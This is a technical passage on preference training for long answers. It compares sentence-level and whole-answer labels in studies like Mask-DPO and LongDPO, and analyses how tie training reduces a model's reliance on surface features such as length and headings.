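DPO may help reinforcement learning by increasing the number of problems it can learn from. A model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all of eight attempts in 92% of cases, and one that solves it 5% of the time will do so in 66%. Training on pairs from a strong and a weak generator can raise the success rate without the model having to succeed first. The model also learns nothing from problems it always solves. Pang and colleagues ran into this limit too, when their supply of ARC pairs shrank from 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third because wrong solutions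 became scarce.

People also use DPO for requests whose answers no program can check, such as advice, summaries and essays. For these requests, the label is again somebody's overall preference between two long pieces of prose.

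## What can one preference teach about a long answer?

Suppose a reader prefers one of two reports on the same subject, each 50 sentences long. The label records only which report the reader preferred, so it contains at most one bit of information, while identifying one false sentence among 50 would take almost six bits.

A preference between two reports is weak evidence about any one part of them, even if the judge is perfect. Suppose each report has ten sections whose quality varies independently and by similar amounts, and the judge always prefers the report with the higher total quality. If the differences in quality are normally distributed, the preferred report has the better third section only about 60% of the time. Under the same assumptions, it has the better version of a given sentence out of 50 about 55% of the time. Because the preferred report is still more likely to have the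 better part, more pairs can make up for the weak signal, but only if similar faults occur in many of them.

### Two reports of 1,000 tokens

A preference pair might contain two 1,000-token reports on the same bridge. The rejected report gives the wrong opening year in a 20-token sentence, and the chosen one has a true sentence in its place. Both reports have ten 8-token headings, which are written as questions in the chosen report and as plain headings in the rejected one. The other 900 tokens are identical.

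Suppose the text shared by both reports cancels out, and training raises the log-probability of every differing token in the chosen report by 0.05 nats and lowers that of its counterpart in the rejected report by the same amount.

| Part of the report | Tokens in each report | Contribution in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 900 | 0 |
| Sentence with the opening year | 20 | 2 |
| Headings | 80 | 8 |

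With β at 0.1, the total of 10 nats gives a margin of 1, and the headings supply 80% of it.

Both assumptions are doubtful. As in the earlier problem about Natalia's clips, identical text cancels exactly only until the reports first differ. After that, an average discrepancy of 0.01 nats per token over 900 tokens would change the total by 9 nats. Training also may not change every token's probability equally. In the false sentence, for example, perhaps only the year needs to change.

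Counting choices is more realistic than counting tokens. Suppose one adjustable number sets the log-odds of a question heading and another sets the log-odds of the right year. The report uses the heading number ten times and the year number once. A gradient step therefore moves the heading number ten times as far, and each unit of that movement adds ten times as much to the margin, so headings contribute 100 times as much as the year. If both choices started at even odds, then when the margin reached 1, the model would choose a question heading with 73% probability and the right year with only 52%.

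But a model that has written one heading as a question will usually write later ones that way too, without being trained to. If it already matches the style of its first heading 95% of the time, each later heading provides only about a tenth as much training signal as the first, and the headings' share of the initial margin falls from 99% to about 78%. A trait repeated throughout a report still has an advantage, but a smaller one than the number of repetitions suggests.

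The effect of many pairs matters more than the effect of one. Across 1,000 pairs about different subjects, the signal from question headings mostly cancels out if they are as common in rejected reports as in chosen ones. If they appear in 550 chosen reports and 450 rejected ones, a net 100 pairs still favour them. Each opening year may appear in only one pair, but false claims may share something the model can detect, such as its own uncertainty when it guesses a date. Training could then discourage guessing in all 1,000 pairs, and this signal could outweigh the one from headings.

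Editing a single detail in a report produces a pair without the heading problem. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) uses such pairs to concentrate the training signal on the edited tokens. Nearly identical answers are also the most prone to likelihood displacement, as the previous section explained.

### Labelling each sentence

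None of the experiments below trains a model on long reports, changes only the size of the labelled unit, and then checks the claims in the reports the model writes. The argument that one preference label teaches a model little about a single false sentence in a long report therefore rests mainly on how DPO works. A direct test would plant false sentences in reports, vary the heading style independently, and measure how much DPO changes each.

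The closest comparison with ordinary DPO comes from Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*. They sampled several answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had another model, ANAH-v2, label every sentence true or false. The answer with the highest share of true sentences became the chosen one, and the answer with the lowest share became the rejected one. Ordinary DPO would also reward any false sentences in the chosen answer and penalise true ones in the rejected answer. Mask-DPO leaves those sentences out of the margin:

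$$\beta\sum_{\text{true }s\in y_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s\mid x,\text{earlier text})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid x,\text{earlier text})}-\beta\sum_{\text{false }s\in y_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s\mid x,\text{earlier text})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid x,\text{earlier text})}$$

Gu and colleagues trained the same model with and without the mask. FactScore, the second measure in the table, breaks an answer into small claims and checks each one. The figures are percentages.

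| Measure | Before | Ordinary DPO | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sentences, according to ANAH-v2 | 49.2 | 68.4 | 77.5 |
| True claims, according to FactScore | 19.4 | 23.4 | 25.6 |

The mask helps by both measures, but ordinary DPO achieves about two thirds of the improvement without it. ANAH-v2 also labelled the training data, so the smaller gain on FactScore is better evidence. The 177 test answers were also short, averaging about four sentences after training with the mask, so one false sentence was a large part of an answer.

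On biographies, which were not in the training data, Mask-DPO raised the model's FactScore from 30.3% to 39.4%. False claims per answer fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but true claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. The model became more accurate partly by making fewer claims. FactTune, an earlier method that uses ordinary DPO on pairs selected for factuality, reached 38.0% and kept 15.9 true claims per answer. Its training data came from a different fact-checker, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the mask.

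Masking also doesn't concentrate the signal on the error. In the bridge example, all 1,000 tokens of the chosen report would stay in the margin (assuming the mask keeps its headings), but only the 20 false tokens of the rejected report would, so the 900 identical tokens would no longer cancel. If every remaining token again moved by 0.05 nats, the true and false versions of the sentence would account for 2 of 51 nats, compared with 2 of 10 under ordinary DPO. The mask prevents training from penalising true sentences in the rejected report, but it also makes training reward everything in the chosen one.

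Another of Gu and colleagues' experiments shows that sentence labels don't stop a model from learning the wrong thing. They gave the model a reference document when it wrote the chosen answers but not when it wrote the rejected ones. After training, only 39.4% of its sentences were true, down from 49.2%. It wrote almost 13 sentences per answer instead of about five, and nearly three times as many false sentences in total. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between prompts. The model plausibly learned to write as much detail as it would with a document, but had to invent the details without one.

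### What an overall score does to each sentence

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured how a score for a whole answer affects its individual sentences. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. The models answered questions from supplied passages, and an answer's score was the share of its sentences that a checker judged to be supported by those passages. Every sentence in an answer got the same push towards being more or less likely.

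| Kind of sentence | Share pushed up, of those that moved |
|---|---|
| Written by the model and supported | 75.5% |
| Copied from the passages | 72.0% |
| Empty, such as "The song was released" | 58.8% |
| Written by the model and unsupported | 20.7% |

The overall score barely distinguished copied sentences from supported ones that the model had written itself, but it was good at discouraging unsupported sentences, which it pushed down about four times out of five. However, the models' answers averaged only about 50 to 100 words before training. One unsupported sentence lowers the score of a four-sentence answer by 25 points but that of a 50-sentence report by only 2, so the score would presumably be much worse at discouraging unsupported sentences in long reports.

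Pham and colleagues then gave credit only to sentences that the model had written itself, that the passages supported, and that were not empty. They compared each sentence's credit with that of every other sentence sampled for the same question. In a test on Qwen3.5-9B, they also trained with the same criteria but one score for the whole answer. A separate judge model found that 4.7% of the model's own sentences were unsupported before training, averaged over five datasets. After training, the share was 4.0% with whole-answer scores and 2.9% with sentence scores. This is good evidence for scoring smaller units, though it comes from reinforcement learning on short answers rather than DPO.

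Human annotators confirmed that Llama-3.1-8B made fewer errors after training with sentence scores. On 250 questions, they judged 24.8% of its sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training. They did not assess the version trained with the same criteria but whole-answer scores, so this test does not show whether sentence scores reduce errors more than whole-answer scores do.

Rewarding smaller units helps only if the criterion is right. When Pham and colleagues rewarded each sentence just for having support, the models copied more than before. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) uses even smaller units, dividing a reward among sentences and then among the tokens of each sentence. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) applies a factual reward only to the tokens that state claims.

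### Training section by section

Studies of longer texts have mostly used larger units. In *LongDPO*, Ping, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that other researchers had already adapted for long writing. They generated each text in up to four steps, with four candidates per step, and used Llama-3.1-70B to score the candidates. The best candidate without a detected inconsistency became the chosen continuation, and a randomly selected alternative became the rejected one. If the chosen continuation scored poorly, Llama-3.1-70B generated a critique and the writing model rewrote the continuation. As with step-level pairs in mathematics, both continuations followed the same earlier text.

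A step could be up to 2,048 tokens long, twice the length of a report in the bridge example. A false sentence could therefore be just as hard to pick out within one step as within a whole report.

GPT-4o rated the quality of the finished texts out of 100:

| Model | Before | Whole-answer DPO | Step pairs, no critiques | Step pairs with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-Llama | 85.1 | 85.7 | 86.3 | 88.3 |
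| LongWriter-Qwen | 85.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 88.5 |

Most of the improvement over whole-answer DPO that Ping and colleagues attribute to finer supervision appears only when they add critiques. Whole-answer DPO used the same instructions but different answers and no critiques, so the fairer comparison is with step pairs without critiques, which did at most 0.6 points better than whole-answer DPO.

Whole-answer labels improved some aspects of long writing. In a test that asked for texts of about 32,000 tokens, the share of assigned subtasks that LongWriter-Llama completed rose from 34.5% to 65.2% with DPO and to 67.0% with LongDPO. One preference may be enough to teach a model to complete all the parts of a long assignment, because doing so affects the whole text.

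Three human judges preferred the model's texts after LongDPO training to its texts from before training in 62% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. The judges did not compare LongDPO with ordinary DPO. Ping and colleagues give examples of better factual accuracy in long texts but do not measure it.

Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, used GRPO to train all their models to write multi-chapter reports, but scored either the whole report or each paragraph. A paragraph received either one overall score or the average of three scores, for coherence, relevance and following the outline. The table gives the models' overall scores on DeepResearch Bench, a test of report writing.

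| Model | Before | One score per report | One score per paragraph | Three scores per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26.09 | 27.60 | 29.55 | 31.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.49 | 33.42 | 34.55 | 35.61 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.85 | 36.03 | 36.48 | 38.84 |

Scoring paragraphs instead of whole reports added 0.45 to 1.95 points. Using three scores added another 1.06 to 2.36, so a good part of the improvement came from more detailed criteria. More segments did not always help. When Xu and colleagues varied the number for Qwen3-8B, six worked best, and eight did slightly worse than one score for the whole report.

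Human annotators also ranked the paragraph-trained model's reports ahead of the report-trained model's, with mean ranks of 1.84 and 2.41, while the untrained model's reports had a mean rank of 2.72. Strict rankings of three reports would give means that add up to 6, but these add up to 6.97, so ties or an error must have affected them. The three paragraph scores measured whether a paragraph followed the outline, fit its surroundings and answered the question. None measured factual accuracy, so a paragraph that gave the wrong year could still score well.

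A paragraph's score is affected by the quality of the other paragraphs, which Xu and colleagues describe as interference. If those other paragraphs vary independently, the interference averages out over many fresh samples, so it slows learning rather than misdirecting it. But DPO on a fixed dataset has no fresh samples to average over.

### When nobody checks every claim

So far, the reader has known which report was better. But checking a report's 50 claims at two minutes each would take 100 minutes, so a rater paid to compare many reports is unlikely to check them all. Suppose only one of two reports contains a false claim, and the rater checks five of the 50 claims in each. The rater has a 10% chance of finding the error, in which case they prefer the other report. Otherwise, they prefer the report with question headings 70% of the time. If headings are unrelated to accuracy, the accurate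 report wins 55% of the time and the report with question headings wins 68%.

These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate the earlier point that hasty inspection lets the appearance of answers influence the labels. Dividing the loss by sentence would not fix this unless somebody also checked the sentences.

Pham and colleagues' results suggest that LLM judges may also miss differences in accuracy when they compare whole answers. Their sentence-level training reduced the share of unsupported sentences by a median of 38% across 20 combinations of model and dataset. Yet two LLM judges preferred the trained models' answers to the original ones only 51.0% and 49.1% of the time, counting ties as half. Most of the original answers had few errors, so many pairs may not have differed in accuracy, and the judges also considered other qualities. Human annotators preferred the new answers in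 22 of 75 pairs and the old ones in 12, a difference that could be due to chance.

Developers can instead base the preference on a count of checked claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) samples ten answers per prompt and pairs two that differ widely in their share of correct claims but are within about 10% of each other in length. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pairs the answers with the highest and lowest factual scores. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) keeps ordinary preference data but corrects labels that conflict with factual accuracy.

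Automatic fact-checkers make mistakes even on single sentences. Pham and colleagues compared their two checkers with human labels. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported sentences, was 0.75 for the checker used in training and 0.81 for the judge used in evaluation.

Preference labels based on factual support can still teach a model surface features, such as copying from the source. Pham and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen3.5-9B on pairs ranked by the share of supported sentences. The proportion of text copied from the source passages rose from 38.8% to 53.4%. When they matched the two answers in each pair for copying and number of sentences, the proportion still rose, to 44.9%. The checkers also favoured sentences that stayed close to the passages without copying them, so the matched pairs may still have rewarded closeness to the source.

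*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) reports a similar problem with short factual answers. All three models tested scored lower after ordinary DPO than without it. For Qwen3-8B, only 13% of the rejected answers were factually wrong, so most pairs had no factual error to correct. The model's average answer shrank from seven words to three.

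## What reduces the reliance on surface features?

A length penalty corrects only a preference for length, and using more generators helped only modestly. AuxDPO addresses a separate problem, a language model that cannot express the true reward. Moya and colleagues propose tie training to reduce reliance on surface features in general. It keeps the DPO loss unchanged and adds ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in surface features. A tie might consist of a valid proof with headings and the same proof without them. A coin toss decides which of the two to mark as chosen.

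### The loss on a tie

Let $m$ be the model's margin for one of the two answers. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$ if the coin favours that answer and $-\log\sigma(-m)$ if it favours the other, so on average it is

$$\ell_{\text{tie}}(m)=-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

At a margin of zero, the loss is 0.69 whichever way the coin lands. At a margin of 1, the loss is 0.31 when the coin matches the model's preference and 1.31 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.81. At a margin of 3, the average is 1.55. Any preference raises the loss more when the coin goes against it than it lowers the loss when the coin matches, so the average loss is lowest at a margin of zero, where the model has no preference.

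For the log-linear model, Moya and colleagues give the gradient in *Selective Tie Learning*:

$$\nabla_{\theta_c}\ell_{\text{tie}}=0,\qquad \nabla_{\theta_s}\ell_{\text{tie}}=\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)\Delta\phi_s$$

Training on the tie moves the surface weights towards indifference until the margin reaches zero. It doesn't directly change the substantive weights, because the two answers have the same substantive features. But a language model doesn't keep algebra and headings in separate parameters, so in practice training on ties could also change how it treats substance.

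### How far the surface weight falls

In the earlier example, winning answers were on average 0.5 units more correct and 0.3 units longer, and the average product of the two differences was 0.4. DPO gave correctness a weight of 0.452 and length a weight of 0.119, both in units of 2/β.

Now make 30% of the training pairs ties whose answers differ in length by $d$ units. The coin tosses cancel out, so the ties don't make winners longer on average. The tied answers are equally correct, so they don't add to the product of length and correctness either. They add only to the average squared difference in length. After dividing by the 70% share of ordinary pairs, the two equations become

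$$\tilde\theta_c+0.4\,\tilde\theta_s=0.5,\qquad 0.4\,\tilde\theta_c+\Big(1+\frac{0.3}{0.7}d^2\Big)\tilde\theta_s=0.3$$

and the weight on length is

$$\tilde\theta_s=\frac{0.3-0.4\times0.5}{0.84+\frac{0.3}{0.7}d^2}$$

| Ties | Weight on correctness | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.119 |
| 30%, squared length difference 1 | 0.468 | 0.079 |
| 30%, squared length difference 4 | 0.484 | 0.039 |

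The numerator is the part of the winners' extra length that correctness doesn't explain. Ties leave it unchanged but enlarge the denominator, so the weight on length shrinks towards zero without reaching it or changing sign. Far fewer ties are needed when the tied answers differ more in length. Halving the weight takes 46% ties if the answers differ by one unit, but only 17% if they differ by two.

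Correctness gains a little weight because some of its effect is no longer attributed to length. Moya and colleagues found the same in a simulation with five substantive and five surface features. As they added ties, the substantive weights moved about four fifths of the way to the values they would have had without surface features in the data.

Ordinary weight decay is less selective because it penalises all large weights. If it added as much to both equations as the larger ties add to the second, the weights would be 0.17 on correctness and 0.09 on length, so the model would rely more on length relative to correctness than before.

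The weight on length depends heavily on how evenly the labels for ties are split between longer and shorter answers. If the shorter answer won every tie in the middle row of the table, the weight would be −0.26, and the model would penalise length more strongly than it had rewarded it. If the longer answer won 60% of the ties, the weight would be 0.146, higher than with no ties. Asking a judge to pick a winner between two nearly equal answers is therefore riskier than flipping a coin, because any slight preference the judge has for length would have the most influence there.

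Ties reduce the weight on a surface feature only if the tied answers differ in that feature, and they can increase the weight on another feature. This follows from the equations of Moya and colleagues, though they don't work through an example. Suppose length and headings are equally useful for predicting the winner once correctness is taken into account, and have a correlation of 0.5. Without ties, each might have a weight of 0.067. Adding 30% ties with a squared length difference of 4 and identical headings lowers the weight on length to 0.020 but raises the weight on headings to 0.090, because headings now act as a proxy for length. With several surface features, the theorem that ties reduce overall reliance needs an extra assumption to rule out badly designed ties. It therefore helps to vary many surface features in the ties.

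Tie training also helped in the neural-network experiment where 128,000 ordinary pairs had been no better than 2,000. When ties made up 25% of the training data, accuracy on pairs with reversed surface features rose from about 25% to about 70%. With little training data, however, ties had hardly any visible effect. The listed settings show that the two answers in each tie had opposite surface features, so the network learned to ignore the same features that the test reversed.

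### Choosing between hotels

In the language-model experiment, Moya and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct descriptions of two invented hotels and asked which was the better choice for a traveller. Price, distance from the destination, star rating and amenities determined the right answer. The descriptions also included seven surface features that didn't matter, such as the street number, the age of the building, the size of the lobby and the number of employees. In the 5,000 training pairs, these features had a correlation of 0.99 with a hotel's true quality, so better hotels nearly always had larger lobbies and more staff.

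To make what they call informative ties, they took two hotels of nearly equal quality, gave one the best surface features and the other the worst, and chose the winner at random. For comparison, they made uninformative ties in which the surface features still followed quality, so two nearly equal hotels also had similar lobbies. Ties made up 30% of the data in both cases. The table shows accuracy in per cent on 2,000 new pairs of each kind.

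| Training | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| With uninformative ties | 91.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| With informative ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

Informative ties raised accuracy by 22.5 points when the correlation was reversed, without lowering accuracy on familiar pairs. Uninformative ties added just as much data but raised accuracy by 10 points less, so the difference must come from the contrast in surface features. When the correlation was absent rather than reversed, the two kinds of tie did about equally well.

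The model did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed. This can happen if surface features run exactly opposite to quality but have less weight, because they then narrow every margin without changing which hotel scores higher. Unrelated surface features, however, sometimes tip a close comparison the wrong way. The drop from 92% to 83% therefore suggests that the model still relied somewhat on surface features.

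(One of the results for ordinary DPO must be wrong. Its overall accuracy of 74.00% with the correlation removed is lower than its accuracy for either hotel position, 74.48% and 77.81%, and an average can't be lower than both of its parts.)

A small share of ties produced much of the improvement in accuracy. In a separate set of runs, accuracy with the correlation reversed rose from 64.1% without ties to about 75.5% with 10% ties, and to 86.4% with 50%. Results also varied less between runs as the share of ties increased.

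The hotel data are synthetic, and a correlation of 0.99 is far stronger than one would expect between, say, length and quality in real answers. The ordinary pairs contain almost nothing that could teach a model to tell lobby size from quality, so ordinary DPO has little chance of learning the difference, and adding ties can help more than it usually would. The surface features also belong to the hotels in the prompt rather than to the model's own writing. The experiment therefore shows that ties can change which evidence a small model uses to make a choice, but not that they would stop a model from padding its answers or filling them with headings.

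### Which ties help most

In *Selective Tie Learning*, published in October 2026, Moya and colleagues ask which ties to use when a developer has more than they want to train on. They first train a model on the ordinary pairs alone and compute its margin on every candidate tie. They keep the ties with the largest margins, in either direction, then train a new model from the same starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

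A tie with a margin of zero teaches nothing, because the model is already indifferent. A large margin helps in two ways. The gradient contains the factor $\tanh(m/2)$, so the tie pushes harder. A large margin also indicates that the two answers differ in features on which the model relies, which makes the push more likely to go in a useful direction. If the differences between tied answers follow a normal distribution with the same correlations as the surface features in the ordinary pairs, the expected reduction in reliance is proportional to

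$$m\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)$$

This is 0.12 at a margin of 0.5, 0.46 at a margin of 1 and 1.52 at a margin of 2. It is therefore about 12 times as large for a tie with a margin of 2 as for one with a margin of 0.5.

The formula gives only an average, and a few ties increase reliance. Moya and colleagues can identify those by calculating each tie's influence, which also accounts for how the rest of the training data counteracts its effect. In log-linear simulations, this calculation correctly predicted whether a tie would help or harm in 99.8% of cases. But it requires gradients, an estimate of the loss's curvature and a separate set of ties for measuring reliance. Selecting by margin did almost as well in the simulations, where 100 selected ties were as good as about 300 random ones.

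Moya and colleagues then tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using a version of the hotel task and an emoji task. The emoji task started from pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer, in which the safe answer was always the preferred one. They inserted copies of one emoji into both answers, usually giving the safe answer more copies in training and fewer in testing. Each tie paired a safe answer containing its emojis with the same answer without them. This task is closer to the usual problem than the hotel task because the surface feature is in the answers. The table shows percentage accuracy when the correlation was reversed.

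| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6 | 92.1 |
| Emojis | 59.3 | 68.4 |

On the hotel data, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. On the emoji data, it took 500 selected ties to beat 750 random ones, and selecting by margin also did better than selecting by the more elaborate influence calculation.

In both tasks, the researchers made the ties by changing only the surface features. Selecting ties by margin could be risky when people or models have judged the answers to be tied, because a large margin may also mean that one answer really is better. Suppose 5% of a pool of 10,000 supposed ties are false, and the model gives a large margin to 60% of the false ties and 10% of the true ones. Selecting the ties with large margins would keep 300 false ties and 950 true ones, so the share of false ties would rise from 5% to 24%.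 Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties, which matters more when ties are selected by margin.

The saving in computation is also smaller than the saving in ties. Scoring a tie takes a forward pass through the trained model and the reference model for each answer, which is roughly half the computation needed to train on the tie once. A developer also needs an extra training run to get the margins, unless an ordinary DPO model already exists. The method would save more if an expert had to check ties before they were used for training, because the expert would need to check only the selected ones.

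### Who decides that two answers are equally good?

The commenter who distinguished careful from hasty inspection also questioned whether anyone can recognise a tie. A careful judge can find pairs that look equally good after a long inspection, but may still be fooled by a subtler appearance of quality, perhaps for the same reasons as a hasty judge. The group accepted this, but replied that tie training can still reduce the weight a model gives to whatever impresses only the hasty judge, even though it can't take the model beyond the best judgement available.

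The reply seems right, but the worked example shows its limit. Suppose the surface feature is polish instead of length, and the careful judge treats one unit of polish as worth 0.1 units of correctness. The judge will then declare a tie when one answer is two units more polished and 0.2 units less correct. Training on such ties pulls the model towards giving polish a tenth of the weight of correctness. With 30% of these ties, the weight on polish falls from 0.119 to 0.070. This is an improvement, though perfect ties would have lowered it to 0.039.

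Declared ties would not improve a model that already ignored polish. In the version of the example where DPO gives the surface feature no weight, the same ties would raise that weight from zero to 0.033. Declared ties therefore help only if the judge who declares them is less swayed by appearance than the model would otherwise be. This is plausible when experts declare the ties and hurried annotators wrote the ordinary labels, but doubtful when one LLM judge does both, particularly if it tends to prefer flattery or bold type.

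Mistakes that favour neither appearance are less serious. Suppose tied answers differ slightly in correctness, with a squared difference of 0.1, and these differences are unrelated to length differences. In the last row of the earlier table, the weight on length would then be 0.042 instead of 0.039, and the weight on correctness 0.463 instead of 0.484. In simulations, Moya and colleagues also found that near-ties still worked when substance varied little compared with surface features. If the judge were so careless that tied answers differed in correctness as much as ordinary pairs do, the weights would be 0.061 on length and 0.333 on correctness. The ties would still reduce the weight on length, but they would also reduce the weight on correctness.

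Ties are also harder to use when people want the feature. Headings may improve a manual, so a manual with headings should not be labelled a tie with the same manual without them. A letter of condolence with and without headings would be a valid tie, but such ties could teach the model to ignore headings everywhere unless the data also contain manuals in which the version with headings is preferred.

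Tie training doesn't in principle require a list of surface features. Annotators could mark pairs of answers as equally good, and those pairs would differ in many ways nobody had thought to name. This would take extra annotation and training. The experiments don't test this version, because the researchers knew the surface features and built the ties around them.

### Edited pairs and neutral pairs

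When a developer does know the feature, editing is the simplest way to make ties. The developer changes the length or formatting of an existing answer and checks that the content has survived. If the developer only suspects what the feature is, Moya and colleagues suggest making such edits along several likely dimensions, such as verbosity, style and formatting. A model asked to change only the length may also change the facts, just as the rewrites mentioned earlier accidentally corrected spelling. Each edit needs checking, which is likely to take more work than generating the text.

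Counterfactual edits can also produce pairs with a definite winner. For example, one could pad a faulty proof, strip the headings from a valid one, and mark the valid proof as chosen. Such pairs teach the model about validity as well as headings, but there is no natural point to stop adding them. In the worked example, suppose the chosen answer in each edited pair is one unit more correct and one unit shorter. If these pairs make up 14% of the data, the weight on length is zero. At 30% it is −0.077, and the model penalises length about as much as it would reward it if 30% of the data were ties with the same contrast instead. Ties are safer in this respect, because adding too many doesn't reverse the preference.

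Moya and colleagues cite two earlier methods from 2025 that resemble tie training. Kim, Oh and Lee use counterfactual pairs to reduce length bias, so they target a feature chosen in advance. RRM, a method for training explicit reward models to resist reward hacking, uses neutral pairs and doesn't depend on a particular feature. Both methods keep many added pairs even after filtering, so training takes more compute.

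RRM gives its neutral pairs soft labels, whereas tie training marks one answer as the winner at random. If a soft label gives each answer a 50% chance of winning, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(m)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is exactly the average tie loss. The two methods therefore teach the same indifference, except that coin tosses add some noise. With 5,000 ordinary pairs and about 2,140 ties, as in the hotel experiment, and a squared length difference of 4, the noise in the worked example would typically shift the weight on length by about 0.007 either way from 0.039. Using every tie twice, once with each label, removes this noise but doubles the cost of training on the ties.

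One can also make tie-like pairs without specifying a surface feature by combining material from different prompts, as Moya and colleagues suggest. For example, two answers about gardening are equally useless to someone asking for a proof, however much they differ in length, tone and formatting. This takes little effort because nobody has to compare the quality of two good answers. In a log-linear model, these pairs would work as well as any other ties, since length has the same weight in every context. A neural network, however, could learn to ignore length only when both answers are irrelevant and still favour it otherwise.

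A developer could also correct a shortcut in the loss, without adding labelled pairs. For small margins, the tie loss is approximately $\log 2+m^2/8$, so training on ties is close to penalising the squared difference in reward between two versions of an answer. The developer can add the same penalty directly when training an explicit reward model. This requires either edited versions of the answers or a way to measure the shortcut, so it works better for length than for a subtle tone of confidence. Other methods have a similar limit. For example, ODIN (2024), which *Selective Tie Learning* cites, separates length from quality inside the reward model, so the developer must already know that length is the problem.

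*Patterning in Practice*, by contrast, keeps the existing preference pairs but reweights them using estimates of how each one affects the reward model's behaviour. This avoids writing new answers, but it can't help much if the data contain hardly any pairs that separate the surface feature from quality. The hotel data, for example, would have very few useful pairs to weight more heavily.

### Answers from the current model

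Preference data are on-policy if the model being trained generated the answers, as in iterative DPO, and off-policy if the answers came from other models or an earlier version of the same model. Collecting on-policy data doesn't require a list of surface features, but every round requires new answers and new labels.

On-policy data clearly help when the surface feature is a particular generator's style. The same model writes both answers, so its style appears in both and mostly cancels out.

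New answers also let the judge see what training has done. Training on fixed pairs led one model to write 81 section headings per answer, and nothing in those pairs indicated that 81 was too many. A judge who saw the new answers would probably prefer those with fewer headings, and the next round of training would reduce the number. The same applies to length, since the implicit reward was related to length mainly on answers the trained models had written.

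As in reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the training signal from headings fades once most answers have them. If a share $p$ of the model's answers have headings, the probability that only one of two independent samples has them is $2p(1-p)$. That is 50% of pairs when half of the answers have headings, but 9.5% when 95% do and 2% when 99% do. The model then has few pairs from which to learn a stronger preference for headings, but also few from which to unlearn its existing one, so headings could remain in nearly every answer after they have stopped predicting the winner. Length has no such limit, because one of two samples is almost always longer.

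None of this corrects a biased judge. If the judge prefers bold type, it will see and reward new answers with more bold type in each round, as in the iterative experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Using human judges in every round would be expensive, so developers mostly rely on reward models or LLM judges, whose biases enter the data each time.

The quality of the labels therefore largely determines whether on-policy data help. Lin and colleagues gained more from further rounds when an explicit reward model chose the winners than when the implicit reward did, and Pang and colleagues used a program to check each solution. Neither experiment measured reliance on surface features directly. A better test would use the same judge in two training runs, one with answers from the current model and one with answers from a fixed set of models, then compare how much each trained model's preferences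 change when only length or formatting changes.

The two approaches could be combined. A judge comparing new answers from the current model will sometimes find no difference in quality, and those pairs could go into the next round as ties instead of being discarded. They would contain the surface features the model uses, including any that training had recently exaggerated, and nobody would have to name those features. The judge would still have to recognise equal quality, and each round would still need fresh labels.
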